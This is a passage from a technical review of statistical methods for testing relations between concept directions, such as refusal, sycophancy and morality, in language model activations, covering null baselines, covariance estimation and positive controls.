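A raw projection isn't enough to show whether the test works. Moral directions scored 0.57 in GPT-OSS's reasoning text, where the test fails, and only 0.40 at OLMo-3-Think's instruction token, where it works. The participation ratio (PR) is also an imperfect guide. GPT-OSS's decision token has a low PR but still passes, so Reblitz-Richardson judges by the positive control. The √(k/PR) formula is only rough. In GPT-OSS's reasoning text, where PR is 5.1, it gives 0.77, well above the measured 0.64. The formula assumes that the subspace's directions follow the axes of variation as closely as the activations do, which evidently isn't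 true there.

All this evidence comes from one author's research program and a handful of models. Reblitz-Richardson demonstrates each kind of failure on only one or two of those models and has no estimate of how many failures the program missed. The geometry is general, but nobody has measured how often it invalidates tests in other people's work.

Where the control does pass, the companion paper compares each result with uniformly random directions, the matched null and the positive control. In OLMo, the refusal direction has a projection of 0.14 onto the moral subspace built from ordinary text. That is about five times the value for uniformly random directions, but below the null's 95th percentile of 0.26 and far below the 0.52 to 0.64 of the moral directions. A direction for the speaker's persona scored 0.51, so even a high projection would not have been specific to morality.

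Reblitz-Richardson argues that cosines between two directions remain informative at the decision token even when projections onto the moral subspace don't. The refusal direction and a direction for moral judgment had absolute cosines of 0.10 in OLMo, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen. The null's 95th percentiles were 0.41, 0.51 and 0.42, respectively. Reblitz-Richardson reads the OLMo and Llama values as active separation, which goes too far because such values are ordinary for unrelated directions. If the null cosines follow a bell curve, more than a third of unrelated pairs in OLMo and about a quarter in Llama would have absolute cosines no larger than those observed. The results don't rule out a moderate relation either. Reblitz-Richardson's rule requires a cosine 0.05 above the 95th percentile, so a cosine of 0.45 in OLMo would still have counted as no detectable coupling.

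### Covariances estimated from too few activations

A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but researchers may have only a few hundred activations to estimate it from. If they use n activations, random draws from the estimate span at most n − 1 dimensions, even if the real activations span more.

This widens the spread of cosines between draws. In the earlier example, where 240 activations made a true PR of about 160 look like 97, the typical size of these cosines rises from 0.079 to 0.102. A cosine of 0.18 would be 2.3 standard deviations from zero under the true covariance, but 1.8 under the estimate.

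The error mostly disappears if one of the two directions is fixed and comes from data that wasn't used to estimate the covariance, as in the test that holds the refusal direction fixed and draws replacements for the sycophancy direction. The average squared cosine is then the share of the estimated variance that lies along the fixed direction, and estimates of this share are right on average even when the sample is small. But if the researcher estimates the covariance from the same activations that produced the refusal direction, the estimate will tend to overstate the variance along that direction.

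A standard remedy is Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance Σ̂ with an isotropic one:

(1 − α) Σ̂ + α (tr Σ̂ / d) I

Here I is the identity matrix and α is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. Adding the identity term makes every eigenvalue positive but also makes the draws more isotropic. In 4,096 dimensions, a weight of 0.3 would raise the PR from 40 to 81 and lower the typical cosine from 0.158 to 0.111. Some of this change offsets the small-sample error, but the correction can easily be too large.

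Quigley measured the overshoot on artificial clouds of 50 to 200 points in 300 dimensions. The points came from an anisotropic Gaussian, so they had no structure beyond their covariance, and a good null should have matched them. But their neighborhood overlap was 2.4 to 5.1 standard deviations above the shrunk null, and their local dimension was 2.9 to 4.6 below it. Quigley normally treats a difference of three standard deviations as evidence of structure. Shrinkage also raised the hyperbolicity ratio relative to the null by 0.6 to 3.9 standard deviations, which could hide the low values expected of tree-like data.

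The two errors therefore have opposite effects when testing whether data have an unusually low dimension. A null built from too few points has a low dimension itself, which hides the effect, while a shrunk null exaggerates it. (Quigley at one point gives the first bias the opposite sign, but draws that occupy fewer dimensions should have a lower estimated dimension.) To avoid both errors, Quigley bases the conclusions about cluster centers on sets of more than 600 centers, at least twice the number of dimensions. In those sets, the excess overlap was 40 to 69 standard deviations.

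The number of activations needed depends on the measurement. Cosines between draws depend mainly on the largest eigenvalues, so n has to be many times PR. For measurements that depend on the low-variance axes, n has to be many times d, which requires far more activations.

### Do concepts avoid the high-variance axes?

A covariance-matched null assumes that an unrelated direction would lie mostly along the axes where activations vary most. Acharya and colleagues found that many concept directions lie mostly along the axes where activations vary little. For each of 27 concepts, such as male–female, country–capital and verb endings, they computed a mean-difference direction from the final-layer activations of single words in 17 models. They then measured how much of each direction's squared length lay along each eigenvector of the output vocabulary's covariance matrix.

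In one of their summaries, Acharya and colleagues start from the axis with the most variance and add axes until they contain half of a direction's squared length, then record the share of the variance that these axes hold. For a covariance-matched direction the share is about 50%, because its squared length is spread across the axes roughly in proportion to their variance. Uniformly random directions averaged 75.8%, and concept directions averaged 92.6%. Half of a typical concept direction's squared length therefore lies on axes that together hold only about 7% of the variance, a pattern they call spectral anti-concentration.

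The gap between concepts and random directions was clear in 14 of the 17 models. It was about zero in the two Llama 3.2 models and reversed in OLMoE, where concepts scored 62.0% and random directions 73.6%.

Building the directions by subtracting one word's activation from another's could have produced part of the effect, because the subtraction may cancel most of the high-variance part. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with SAE entries and with the weights of linear probes, neither of which involves subtraction. They scored these directions on a scale where negative values mean more weight on low-variance axes, and all the averages were negative.

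But zero on this scale is the score of covariance-matched directions, not uniformly random ones. In the nine Qwen models, uniformly random directions scored between −0.16 and −0.21. Linear probes in Qwen2.5-3B scored −0.185, close to the −0.175 for random directions in the same model. SAE entries scored −0.24 to −0.28 in two Gemma models and −0.193 in Llama-3.1-8B, which is within the range for random directions in the Qwen models. The checks show that probe and SAE directions don't favor high-variance axes as covariance-matched directions do, but the checks are much weaker evidence that concepts avoid those axes more than random directions do.

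Acharya and colleagues also didn't center the covariance matrix, so its top axis partly reflects the average vocabulary vector, which cancels when one word's vector is subtracted from another's. This probably explains why differences between random pairs of vocabulary vectors also scored about −0.10. Differences between related words, such as "king" and "queen", showed the opposite pattern and lay mainly on high-variance axes.

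The largest gap in the evidence is that it comes from the vocabulary's covariance, whereas a covariance-matched null normally uses the covariance of the activations. Reblitz-Richardson's refusal direction is a more direct example. OLMo's activations varied less along it than along practically all covariance-matched random directions. The four refusal directions in GPT-OSS also ranked in the lowest tenth by variance. By contrast, the sycophancy vector that Luo and colleagues tested lay almost entirely within the top eight principal components. The variance evidently differs between concept directions, so researchers need to measure it along the particular direction they are testing.

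### Choosing a null for a low-variance direction

If a direction lies on low-variance axes, a covariance-matched null is too strict a test for showing that it is related to something else. The direction will overlap less than the random draws simply because it has little variance, so it is also too easy to conclude that it is unrelated.

OLMo's refusal direction may be a case of the second error. Its projection of 0.14 onto the moral subspace is low compared with covariance-matched vectors, but those vectors tend to lie along high-variance axes and refusal does not. Random directions with as little variance as refusal might typically have projections well below 0.14. The comparison with moral directions still shows that any relation is weak, but the matched null can't rule one out.

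A fairer null would keep the direction's own distribution over the principal components. Let E₁, …, E_d be the shares of its squared length on each component. The researcher keeps these shares and gives each component a random sign. Every draw then has exactly as much variance as the original direction. If a fixed second direction has shares F₁, …, F_d, its cosine with the draws averages zero and has a standard deviation of

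√(E₁F₁ + … + E_dF_d)

This is 1/√d if either direction is spread evenly over all the components, and 1/√PR if the shares of both follow the variance.

If the sycophancy and refusal directions were spread evenly over the same 2,000 low-variance components, the standard deviation would be 1/√2,000, or 0.022. Their cosine of 0.08 would be 3.6 standard deviations from zero, and only about one unrelated pair in 3,000 would reach it. Against a covariance-matched null with a PR of 40, the same cosine is half a standard deviation from zero.

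This null can mislead if most of the direction lies on one or two components, because flipping signs then mainly produces near-copies of the direction or its opposite, much like the alignment leakage in steering tests. It also treats the direction's distribution over the axes as given, even though that distribution may be part of how the model represents the concept.

### Could the test have found anything?

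A positive control is the most direct way to find out whether a test can detect an effect. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies what models can report about their own computation, uses two. The first is a linear probe, which checks that an intervention on the activations leaves a readable trace for the model to report. The second is a model fine-tuned to report such interventions, which checks that the full procedure would register a correct report. On Mistral-7B, the probe scored 0.750, a margin of 0.250, while the 95th percentile of the margin with shuffled labels was 0.125.

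The paper also warns against requiring a result to beat the largest null draw, because that maximum tends to rise with the number of draws. For a normal distribution, it averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean with 100 draws and 3.9 with 10,000, so estimating the null more carefully, with more draws, would make the test harder to pass. Using a fixed percentile as the threshold avoids this problem.

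Researchers can also check a statistic by planting an effect of known size in artificial data. Nadaf did this for each main statistic before measuring any model, and also simulated data with no effect. A usable test had to reject a true null no more often than intended, recover the planted effect, and give larger values for larger effects. The simulations led Nadaf to rule out one naive comparison in advance.

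A null result against a stronger baseline can rule out very little. A test with a threshold of 0.05 will detect a real overlap 80% of the time only if the overlap is at least about 2.8 standard deviations of the null. That is a cosine of 0.044 for uniformly random directions in 4,096 dimensions, but 0.44 for covariance-matched ones at a PR of 40. Collecting more sycophancy and refusal examples wouldn't help much, because the width of the covariance-matched null depends on the shape of the activations, not the number of contrast pairs.

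More data also won't help if the outcome has no room to change. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between matched requests in Llama and found that refusal changed erratically, sometimes in the wrong direction. But the model was already refusing 83% to 100% of those requests. The same patch changed its moral judgments consistently, which showed that the intervention worked and the problem was the saturated refusal rate. The confidence interval for the main ratio ran from −2.3 to 4.9, and a calculation from the saved data showed that no feasible number of examples would narrow it enough.

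Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, if an intervention doesn't beat its control, the researcher may say only that the claim is "not established" for that intervention, site and strength. This caution is justified because the model could still use the information in a different subspace, or in a form that no single direction captures.

A test that rejects every null can also leave the main claim unsupported. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined SAE features that are unusually active before a particular token. None of 16 deliberately meaningless features passed the test for this association. The researchers then removed 405 real features that had passed, one at a time, and checked whether this hurt the model's prediction of the associated token more than its prediction of other tokens. It did for 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity.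 The share ranged from 24% to 58% across the layers tested, and some features that failed may have had effects too small for the removal test to detect.
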